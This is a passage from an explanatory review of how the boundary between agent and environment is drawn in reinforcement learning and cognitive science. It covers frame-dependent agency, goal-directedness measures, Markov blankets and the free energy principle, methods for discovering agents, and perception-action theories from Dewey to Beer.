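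Where the boundary is drawn can change which policy is optimal, but not the average reward of a fixed policy, which anyone can measure by running the policy many times without deciding where the agent ends. The effect on the optimal policy can cause practical problems. For example, if the state of a simulated game includes the random-number generator, nothing in the game is random, and the optimal player knows every dice roll in advance. Programs that plan by saving and reloading the computer's memory play this version of the game, and researchers have trained neural networks to imitate them.

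Jiang shows that such imitation can fail completely. An example is a game that ends in either room A or room B. Good play makes room A more likely, and room A is always at least as likely as room B. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 in room A, and pressing the right button gives a reward of 1 in room B. A learner that can't tell the rooms apart should play for room A and press left. An expert that can tell them apart gets the reward in either room, so it has no reason to care which one it reaches. Its earlier moves may therefore be arbitrary, in which case the learner gains nothing from copying them.

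Some set-up choices change the task itself, even though they look like choices about where to draw the boundary. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that two common Atari software packages end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two others wait until the game is over. This setting can greatly affect how well agents perform, whereas describing the shrunken screen differently has no effect on performance.

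### The four commitments behind "agent"

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend the point from value functions to agency, which they define as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Adapting a definition by Barandiaran and colleagues, they require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice. Together the four choices make up a reference frame, so the same system can be an agent in one frame and not in another.

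One example of a movable boundary comes from the physicist Niels Bohr, who considered a person holding a stick. The percept is contact at the tip if the stick is part of the agent, and pressure on the palm if it is part of the environment. The first description suits a person feeling their way with the stick, and the second suits a person examining it. Similarly, a thermostat's action is flipping a switch if the boundary excludes the heater, and giving off heat if the boundary includes it.

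In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the "extended mind", the idea that things outside the body can be part of a person's memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea mathematically. For example, a reader who folds down a page to keep her place can later see from the fold that she was there before. The paper proves that whenever one observation guarantees that an earlier one occurred, at least one observation can be dropped from the history without making the next observation harder to predict.

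They also trained simple learners to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A learner with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 weights that could not. However, the experimenters had drawn that path, so it served more as a guide than as a memory. When learners left their own fading trails, the advantage was statistically significant for only one size of learner. Still, the results suggest that how much memory an agent needs depends partly on what its surroundings record.

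To illustrate the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Falling could count as something the wall does, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. They rely on a causal analysis by Kenton and colleagues, who state that whether a model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller includes. If a model includes only the temperature and the switch, the thermostat looks like the source of the heating. This is less clear if the model also includes the householder who turns the dial. Similarly, in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the division between the variables a model explains and those it takes as given is specific to each agent.

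Goals are too easy to attribute. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of doing so, and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed that any behaviour is consistent with a reward that is always zero, because every action is then optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every system has some interpretation in terms of goals and beliefs. For any deterministic system, one such interpretation makes its actual behaviour uniquely optimal, because the system "believes" that the slightest departure from that behaviour would remove all chance of success. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works in nearly the same way.

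The last commitment concerns what counts as adapting. A thermostat that switches on in the cold is adaptive if any response to an input counts, but not if adapting requires learning, because it always responds to the same reading in the same way. A theorem from the 2023 paper on continual reinforcement learning generalises this to all policies.

The case for frame-dependence therefore combines theorems from other papers with argument. Its weakest citation is the one about the boundary. Abel and colleagues rely on a numbered proposition by Jiang, but it proves a different claim, that no algorithm can reliably tell from a finite sample whether a learner's functions include the correct one. Jiang lists the quantities that change with the boundary in a separate discussion.

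Abel and colleagues call their argument "purely philosophical" and leave a formal definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. Even if every judgement of agency needs a frame, all reasonable frames might agree about a particular system. To rule this out, the proof would have to identify two reasonable frames that disagree about whether the system meets all four conditions together. Such a pair probably exists for the thermostat, because of the two meanings of "adapting", but it is less obvious that one exists for a bird.

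### Swapping the agent and the environment

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) points out that the formal definitions of agent and environment, the two sides of the line, have the same form. Swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

The paper uses this symmetry to relate two quantities. An agent's empowerment is how much its actions influence what it later observes, and its plasticity is how much its observations influence what it later does. When the agent moves first, its plasticity over $n$ steps in a given environment is

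$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1};\, A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the next action, once the earlier actions are known. Swapping the roles of agent and environment turns this measure into the environment's empowerment, so the agent's capacity to be influenced always equals the environment's empowerment. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for example, Alice's power to influence Bob equals Bob's capacity to be influenced by her.

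An agent's influence on its environment and the environment's influence on the agent cannot both be at their maximum over the same period. The paper's example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has the most to react to. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse learns nothing new from the light.

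Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. But by their own theorem, the environment passes this test whenever the agent does, so if a thermostat counted as an agent, the room it is in would too. The test also excludes every agent in a deterministic environment, where the agent's past actions already fix what it observes. They acknowledge that this exclusion is odd and suggest measuring the effect of observations on the agent's memory instead.

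The symmetry holds because these definitions leave out reward. In Sutton's model, reward travels only from the world to the agent, which gives the two sides different roles. The exchange of signals alone cannot show which side is the agent, so something else, such as a goal, has to distinguish them.

### Ranking frames by prediction

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one can predict what a system will do from its physics, from what it was designed to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last the intentional stance and held that it is justified when it is useful for prediction. Abel and colleagues suggest that this test could become a principle for choosing frames.

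Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already built a test of this kind, which compares describing a system by its mechanism with describing it by a goal. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's curved path better than a wish to reach the ground does. For a Go program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

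In the experiment, a triangle moves around a grid containing four balloons. The "device" hypothesis is that each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly ahead. The "agent" hypothesis is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, perhaps with mistakes. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, and the scores show how badly each predicted the moves, so lower is better.

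| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, narrowly |
| Changes balloons midway, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
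| The same moves, if agents may not switch goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |

For the direct route, the difference gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". So descriptions can be ranked, sometimes decisively. But the last two rows describe the same moves, and allowing agents to switch goals turns odds of about a trillion to one for "device" into even longer odds for "agent". The result also depends on which goals are considered, and "avoid walls" was not among them.

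MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two-way choice with a scale. They measure how much better than chance one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. A mouse that can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

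A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that always goes away from it gets the same score, because its moves are just as predictable. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, which rules out many silly attributions of goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that such scores measure only how well a model fits a system. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and all three goals predict the same moves in the maze. They also doubt that examining a system's internals would help identify its goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program could not determine from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence, because reading raw weights is a crude way to examine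 a network.

Experiments can break many of these ties. Offering the mouse bread would distinguish hunger from a taste for cheese. Finer distinctions will always remain, but those that matter to an observer usually predict different behaviour in situations they care about. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

Other formal work has not settled how to rank interpretations. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with rational beliefs and goals, without comparing predictions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet identify the better of two consistent interpretations, and suspect that doing so requires considering the limits on a system's memory and computation.

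A description can therefore be relative to an observer without being arbitrary. Once the observer has chosen what to predict and which hypotheses to compare, the data can favour one description over another, regardless of the observer's preference. But these rankings settle only part of a frame. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, and MacDermott and colleagues start from a causal model whose variables someone has chosen, so neither method could determine whether Bohr's stick is part of the person holding it.

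## Can an agent be found in a system without being told where it is?

Someone studying an unfamiliar system, such as a mixture of molecules or a large computer program, may not know which variables are percepts and which are actions. Researchers have looked for agents in such systems using three clues: a statistical boundary between inside and outside, behaviour that would change if its effects changed, and behaviour that a goal explains better than a mechanism does.

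### Reading off a Markov blanket

The statistical boundary is the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s as a tool for calculating with many variables at once. A blanket separates the variables inside it, $z$, from those outside, $s$. Once an observer knows the blanket variables, $b$, the outside gives no further information about the inside:

$$p(s, z \mid b) = p(s \mid b)\, p(z \mid b)$$

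Suppose that arrows show which variables directly influence which, and that the arrows never form a loop. The blanket of a variable then consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. A thermostat in a room with a gas heater might look like this:

$$\text{weather} \to \text{temperature} \to \text{reading} \to \text{switch} \to \text{heat} \leftarrow \text{gas supply}$$

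The switch's direct cause is the reading, its direct effect is the heat, and the heat's other direct cause is the gas supply. Those three variables are the switch's Markov blanket. Anyone who knows them learns nothing more about the switch from the weather or the temperature.

The gas supply is included because it carries information about the switch once we know whether the heater is hot, even though the switch and the gas have no influence on each other. Suppose the switch is on half the time, there is gas half the time, and the heater is hot only when both are true. If the heater is cold, the chance that the switch is on is 1/3, but it drops to 0 if we also know there is gas.

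The rule gives a blanket for any set of variables the modeller chooses as the inside. If the inside is the temperature, the blanket is the weather and the reading. If the inside is the reading and the switch, the blanket is the temperature, the heat and the gas supply. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) points out that a blanket still separates the inside from the outside when an influence is removed, but may not when one is added. If sunlight could flip the switch directly, for example, the old blanket would no longer separate the switch from the weather.

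### The free energy principle and active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to define what a thing is. His *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not influence, and active states, which external states do not influence. External states affect sensory states, which affect internal states, which affect active states, which affect external states. This is the agent-environment loop, with sensory states as percepts and active states as actions. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) gives the example of a bacterium, whose blanket includes its membrane and potentially the flagella that propel it.

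According to Friston's free energy principle, the internal states of anything that has a blanket and is in a steady state will look as if they are inferring the external states. In a steady state, the long-run probabilities of a thing's states stay fixed even while energy flows through it. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) gives the argument in two steps.

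They begin with how the system moves. Let $p(x)$ be the long-run probability of state $x$. Its surprisal, $\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$, is high for rare states. Random disturbances keep pushing the system towards rare states, so if the probabilities are to stay fixed, something must push it back. The average motion is

$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\, \nabla \Im(x)$$

$\Gamma$ is the strength of the disturbances, and its term moves the system towards lower surprisal. The $Q$ term moves the system between equally probable states, much as a planet goes round its orbit. With the right kind of blanket, the internal and active states move towards lower surprisal, and their motion depends only on themselves and the rest of the blanket.

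The other step interprets this motion as inference. Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Suppose that when a bacterium's receptors are full, there is sugar outside 90% of the time and a chemical inside the bacterium averages 7 units. When the receptors are empty, the figures are 20% and 3 units. An observer who knew this could read 7 units of the chemical as a 90% belief that there is sugar outside.

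Free energy measures how well such beliefs fit:

$$F = \Im + D\left[\,q \,\|\, p\,\right]$$

Here $\Im$ is the surprisal of the internal and blanket states, $q$ is the belief the observer reads into the internal states, $p$ is the correct distribution given the blanket, and $D$ is the nonnegative gap between $q$ and $p$. The name "free energy" is an analogy, and *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) stresses that this quantity is not a physical free energy.

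Active inference is the free-energy principle's theory of behaviour. An agent can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs to fit its sensory states, or by acting so that its sensory states fit what it expects. For example, a person who expects to be warm but feels cold can put on a coat. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (2020) describes living creatures as continually bringing about the sensory data they prefer, namely those compatible with their survival. The states that an agent tends to occupy thus serve as its goals, and the theory needs no separate reward.

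### How many systems meet the conditions

Early versions of the argument did not distinguish between the inside and the outside never influencing each other directly and their being statistically independent once the blanket's present state is known. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proved by counterexample that neither condition implies the other.

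A simpler example shows why the absence of direct influence is not enough. A lamp flashes red or green at random every second, and two people in separate rooms each write down the colour of the previous flash. They don't influence each other and are connected only through the lamp. But even when the lamp's present colour is known, their notes remain perfectly correlated, because both record its previous colour.

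Friston and colleagues accept that the two conditions are independent. They reply that the principle applies only when both hold, and that this was not explicit in early papers. They add that Pearl's rule of direct causes and effects does not carry over to the equations of motion.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues studied the simplest relevant systems, which are linear and weakly coupled. They found that the conditions hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters". Systems that meet the conditions lack the asymmetries between perception and action expected in living things. Aguilera and colleagues expect the conditions to hold no more often in nonlinear systems.

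The claim about inference also has problems. Biehl and colleagues show that Friston's original lemma is false as stated, and that even where it holds, his argument does not establish that the internal states encode the correct beliefs. Friston and colleagues answer that the size of the gap $D$ does not matter, because lowering free energy and lowering surprisal produce the same motion if the gap is the same everywhere. They admit that nothing guarantees this. They also offer a reading on which the inference is always exact, but it stipulates that the internal states stand for the correct distribution, so the appearance of inference is little evidence of what the system can do.

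Aguilera and colleagues object that the argument also relies on averages that leave out history. For the thermostat with two thresholds, averaging over all the times the room is at 20 degrees gives a heater that is half on. Friston and colleagues agree that the appearance of inference emerges only on average, and compare this to neuroscientists averaging a brain's responses over many trials. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to the statement that organisms on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, which is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next.

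*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) replies to this critique by discussing an ambiguity in how earlier papers described the motion of a system's most likely state. It maintains that Aguilera and colleagues misread surprisal and free energy. These objections all concern the claim that agents that minimise free energy can be expected wherever there is a blanket. As Biehl and colleagues note, the objections do not affect engineers who build such an agent.

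### Boundaries that move

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg et al., 2022) objects that Friston's followers have mistaken a statistical tool for a physical boundary. A blanket is part of a model, and which one a researcher finds depends on modelling decisions. The gas supply, for example, belongs to the blanket of a thermostat's switch, but nobody would call it part of the thermostat's surface. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) raises a similar worry that researchers confuse a model with the system it describes when they say that such systems literally perform inference.

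Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, work within Friston's framework but concede much of this. They write that a blanket shows one possible way to divide a system in two, "and nothing else". They justify a division by how useful it is for prediction, as Dennett justifies the intentional stance.

Beck and Ramstead's version also avoids the problem with the lamp, because it defines blankets over whole histories. Anyone who knows every past flash can work out both notes, so neither note gives further information about the other. But this definition makes blankets extremely common. Every particle has one at every moment, and there are far more if boundaries may move. To choose among them, Beck and Ramstead add a preference for the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

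Beck and Ramstead's algorithm uses measurements of many small elements over time to label each element as object, boundary or environment. An element's label can change, but not directly from object to environment. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating a few large-scale variables that summarise each group. Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times on each system and keep the best-scoring result.

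- **Newton's cradle.** An older method that requires fixed boundaries always picks out the middle of the five balls. The new one most often labels the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment, with a brief boundary at each collision. Its second most common answer makes the stationary balls the boundary between a moving ball on the left and one on the right.
- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm labels the flame as an object that travels along the fuse, with a boundary in front and another behind, and the object disappears when the flame goes out. Critics had used flames as a counterexample because matter passes through them. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.
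- **A simulated cell.** Given room for 11 objects, the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, early and late forms of the membrane, and loose and tight forms of the nucleus.

The experiments show that an algorithm can find moving boundaries that match human intuition. But most people wouldn't call a flame an agent, and the method doesn't distinguish flames from agents. The equations have the same symmetry as the formal definitions of agent and environment, so the statistics of a blanket give a policy for the outside as well as the inside. In a test on a single point moving chaotically between two regions, the algorithm labeled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other, and the labels could just as well have been swapped. The algorithm also approximates all motion as linear, and Beck and Ramstead warn that it can't yet make reliable predictions.

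### Agents as systems that would adapt

A test for agency has to distinguish agents, such as mice, from non-agents, such as flames. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

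Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four, these numbers swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

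To express this, Kenton and colleagues draw a mechanised causal graph. Its ordinary variables here are the mouse's decision $D$, its position $X$ and its utility $U$ (1 for cheese, 0 for none). Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines its value. The mechanism $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde{X}$ is how slippery the ice is, and $\tilde{U}$ is where the cheese tends to be.

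An experimenter changes one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn. If another mechanism responds, the experimenter draws an arrow to it from the one that was changed. The policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, so there are arrows from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ and from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

Further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position mattered only as a means. Utility affects no other variable, so the mouse must care about it for its own sake. If the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, the mouse stops adapting to the cheese too, which confirms that it was choosing for the sake of the cheese. The method therefore labels $D$ as a decision and $U$ as its goal, without anyone specifying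 these roles in advance.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer under five assumptions. Two are demanding because they require that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable. Another assumption rules out some ordinary cases, in which the method counts two agents that share a goal as one, or misses an agent that can affect its own goal only through another agent's reaction to its policy.

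By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Similarly, the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about where simple agents get their goals, though it means the test may identify something other than the system someone wanted to know about.

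The choice of variables can change the answer. For example, a blueprint determines how a thermometer is made, which determines whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

All three answers are reasonable, as Abel and colleagues would expect, but a poor model can still mislead. In actor-critic learning, a common design, an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward. The method finds two agents, or one reward-seeking agent if the model has fewer variables. A researcher who modelled only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system was not trying to influence its reward.

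### Agents and devices

The comparison of agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues needs no intervention, because it works from a record of what the system did. Let $M_g$ be the average probability that the goal-seeking hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and $M_d$ the same average for the mechanical ones. If both kinds of hypothesis start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

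In the balloon experiments, a device could face 24 situations (six kinds of square ahead times four possible previous moves), which allows $4^{24}$ fixed rules, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$. The agent hypotheses had only four goals, each combined with every possible rate of mistakes. The mechanical hypotheses therefore spread their probability over many more kinds of behaviour, which helps explain why a direct run to a balloon counted so strongly in favour of "agent". When the triangle changed balloons midway, the method identified the new target with certainty only after the triangle had entered the corridor leading there.

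Orseau and colleagues also consider using all computer programs as the device hypotheses. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device. That description is longer by at most a constant, which limits the odds in favour of "agent" however long the record is. Penalising slow programs largely removes this problem, but it penalises devices for computing plans without penalising agents for the same work, so everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. The verdict then depends partly on how the observer sets the two penalties.

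Kenton and colleagues argue that the method can mistake an accident for a purpose, as with the rock in the pipe, because it uses only what a system actually does. They also argue that it fails when very few behaviours are possible. The formulas from the balloon experiments support this second criticism. If a mouse faces the same two-way choice 1,000 times and always goes right, both kinds of hypothesis give its behaviour a probability of 1/1,001, so the odds remain even. Moving the cheese would be far more informative. But an observer can't always intervene, and Orseau and colleagues' method could work from an animal's tracks.

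### What each method needs in advance

| Method | What the researcher must supply | What the method finds |
|---|---|---|
| Beck and Ramstead | small-scale measurements, a maximum number of objects, a preference for simple descriptions | objects and their boundaries |
| Kenton and colleagues | a list of variables, and ways to measure each one and change its mechanism | decisions, goals and which belong together |
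| Orseau and colleagues | the system's inputs and outputs, a model of its environment, lists of possible goals and devices | whether a goal or a mechanism explains the behaviour better |

Only Beck and Ramstead's method searches for the boundary itself, and it can't identify which side is the agent. A researcher could combine the methods by using moving Markov blankets to propose candidates, then changing the effects of each candidate's actions to see which candidates adapt. Someone would still have to choose the original measurements and know enough about each candidate to change what its actions do.

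## Can perception, thought and action be separated?

In the agent-environment framework, percepts come in and actions go out, which can suggest a matching order inside the agent. On this view, the agent senses the state of the world, works out what to do, and then does it with its muscles or motors. Roboticists call this "sense-think-act". The psychologist Kenneth Craik described an early version in the 1940s, in which a stimulus becomes an internal representation, thinking derives new representations from it, and these turn back into action.

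*Artificial Interactionism* (2022) objects to what it calls isolated perception, where the processes that produce an agent's percepts run independently of those that choose its actions. One of its examples is a program that learned to play Atari games from pixels, because the program receives the screen as a finished image. The example is doubtful by the paper's own definition, because training adjusted the program's image processing and its choice of moves together, so what it learned to pick out on the screen depended on what it needed to play.

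The framework doesn't require a sense-think-act sequence, since a policy can map histories to actions by any process. One can therefore reject that sequence and keep percepts and actions, though some critics want to reject those too.

### Dewey's circuit

In the 1890s many psychologists hoped to build their subject on the reflex arc, a chain from a stimulus through the brain to a response. Their stock example was a child who sees a candle, reaches for it, gets burned and pulls back. They usually described the light as the stimulus for reaching and the burn as the stimulus for pulling back.

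Dewey replied in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896) that the sequence begins with the act of looking. Movements of the head and eyes help determine what the child sees. Looking then guides the hand all the way to the candle, and if the eyes wander, the hand goes astray. The burn changes what the child sees next time into a light that means pain, rather than simply replacing one sensation with another.

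Dewey's other example is a sudden loud noise, which is a different experience for someone reading, hunting or keeping watch alone at night. Hearing it already involves the posture of the head and the tension of the ear muscles. Dewey concluded that stimulus and response are roles within an activity and that one event can play both, so he described the process as a circuit rather than an arc. For example, a child who has sometimes enjoyed bright lights and sometimes been burned by them will hesitate and look harder before reaching for one. Looking is a response to the child's doubt about whether to reach, and it also supplies the stimulus that resolves that doubt.

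This is a good argument against a one-way chain, but the agent-environment framework already has a circuit. The child's reaching changes the next percept, and because policies depend on histories, the same noise can lead a hunter and a reader to do different things. The remaining disagreement is partly about words. In the framework, a percept is the signal that crosses the boundary, which is the same for the hunter and the reader, while Dewey uses "stimulus" for what that signal means to someone in the middle of doing something.

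### Perceiving by moving

The psychologist James Gibson, whose main work appeared in 1979, argued that animals perceive by exploring their surroundings and picking up information, with no need to build an inner picture. When an animal moves, the light reaching its eyes changes in lawful ways, and the patterns that stay constant specify what is around it. Standard theories of vision instead ask how the brain reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from a flat, ambiguous image on the retina. Gibson thought these theories made the problem too hard by keeping the observer still.

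Gibson also held that animals perceive affordances, the opportunities for action that a situation offers to a particular organism. Whether a person can climb a step, for example, depends on the length of their legs. In 1984 the psychologist William Warren showed short and tall men pictures of steps, and both groups judged a step climbable up to a height of about 0.88 of their own leg length. Some reinforcement learning researchers have borrowed the idea by having agents learn which of their actions are available in each situation. These agents still choose from a fixed list, and it is unclear whether anyone could list the affordances open to a living thing.

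In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens have to move themselves to learn to use their eyes. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, one kitten of each pair walked around inside a striped drum while its harness pulled the other along in a gondola. Both saw much the same moving stripes, but only the walker's steps controlled the motion. The walkers later put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The passengers did not put out their paws, and they stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passengers behaved normally.

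The experiment is good evidence that kittens learn to use sight to guide their movements by seeing the effects of those movements. It doesn't show that seeing is a kind of acting, because the passenger kittens may have seen the drop without knowing how to use what they saw. The framework can easily describe the result: the passengers' histories contained almost no information about how their steps changed their percepts.

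Baseball provides a case where moving well replaces a calculation. One might expect a fielder to estimate the ball's speed and direction, predict where it will land and run there. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that a simpler method would work. Ignoring air resistance, suppose a ball has horizontal speed $v$ and is coming straight towards a fielder who is standing exactly where it will land. If $\alpha$ is the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball after $t$ seconds, and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, then

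$$\tan \alpha = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. For a fielder in the wrong place it doesn't. Here are its values for a ball that travels at 20 metres per second horizontally, stays up for four seconds and lands 80 metres away:

| Fielder's distance from the batter | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 m (too close) | 0.267 | 0.560 | 0.980 |
| 80 m (right place) | 0.245 | 0.490 | 0.735 |
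| 90 m (too far back) | 0.210 | 0.392 | 0.490 |

If the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rises faster and faster, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if the rise slows down, the ball will drop in front. A fielder who follows Chapman's rule and runs so as to keep the rise steady will meet the ball without knowing where it will land. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed catches in the 1990s and found that the fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent close to zero. They also arrived at about the same time as the ball, although they could have run to the landing spot and waited. Later, Philip Fink and colleagues had experienced players catch balls in virtual reality and altered the ball's fall in mid-flight. The players' runs fitted Chapman's rule better than they fitted a prediction of the landing point.

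*The dynamics of perception and action* gives similar accounts of braking a vehicle, balancing an object and bouncing a ball on a racquet. In each, a person uses simple control laws, and stable behaviour arises from the person's interaction with a structured environment.

The fielder acts in order to keep a percept a certain way. William Powers, an engineer by background, argued in the 1970s that all behaviour works like this. In the simplest version of his theory, an organism compares a perception $p$ with a reference value $r$ and acts with strength $G$ against the difference. The perception is the sum of the action's effect $o$ and an outside disturbance $d$:

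$$o = G\,(r - p), \qquad p = o + d, \qquad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{G\,r + d}{1 + G}$$

Suppose a driver wants to be 0 centimetres from the middle of the lane, and a crosswind would push the car 50 centimetres to the right. With $G = 99$, the car ends up only half a centimetre to the right, because the driver's steering moves it 49.5 centimetres to the left. The steering almost exactly cancels the wind, although the driver can't see the wind. As the wind changes, the steering varies but the perceived position in the lane hardly changes. Powers therefore recommended finding out what an organism is doing by disturbing things and seeing which of them it protects. His reference value belongs to the organism, unlike the reward in Sutton's model, which comes from the world. The account of action in active inference is similar to Powers's.

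*Artificial Interactionism* applies the same idea to software. Its basic units are small control loops, such as moving a touch sensor for a set time and expecting a reading in a certain range. The agent chooses which loop to attempt and learns which one actually took place, so its input is always the outcome of something it tried.

### Two coupled systems

The philosopher Susan Hurley called the sense-think-act picture the "classical sandwich", with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling. She argued that it confuses perception with input and action with output. Moving around changes what reaches the senses, but Hurley made the stronger claim that what a person perceives can depend on their output even when the input stays the same. For example, if someone with paralysed eye muscles tries to look to the right, neither the eye nor the image on the retina moves, but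 the scene seems to jump.

Since histories include actions, a policy can depend on the failed command. But this supports Hurley's point about explanation, because no stage that processes only input could explain the jump.

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, offers a mathematical alternative to the sandwich. He treats the agent and the environment as two dynamical systems, each of which has a state and a rule for how that state changes. In simplified form,

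$$\frac{dx_A}{dt} = A\big(x_A,\, S(x_E)\big), \qquad \frac{dx_E}{dt} = E\big(x_E,\, M(x_A)\big)$$

Here $x_A$ is the state of the agent and $x_E$ the state of the environment. $S$ gives the effect of the environment on the agent's senses, and $M$ gives the effect of the agent's motors on the environment. Both states change continuously and at the same time. The agent and environment together form one larger system, and behaviour is the path that this system follows. A sensory signal alters how the agent's state is already changing, rather than selecting a response.

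Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analyses a simulated agent of this kind in detail. Objects fall towards it, and it moves left or right to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses distances along seven rays and has 14 artificial neurons, whose connections an evolutionary algorithm tuned. The whole system has 16 changing numbers: the states of the neurons and two positions. The object's height $y$ above the agent and its horizontal position $x$ relative to the agent change as

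$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -3, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,(o_{13} - o_{14})$$

where $o_{13}$ and $o_{14}$ are the outputs of the two motor neurons. Both positions affect the sensors, which affect the other neurons, which move the agent and so change $x$ again.

The best agent averaged 97.08% over 10,000 random trials. It first centres any object, then scans back and forth across it, and finally either settles underneath or moves away. Beer looked for the place where it tells circles from diamonds:

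- He found no neuron that detects circles or corners. The agent mainly responds to an object's width, but no combination of neurons seemed to stand for width.
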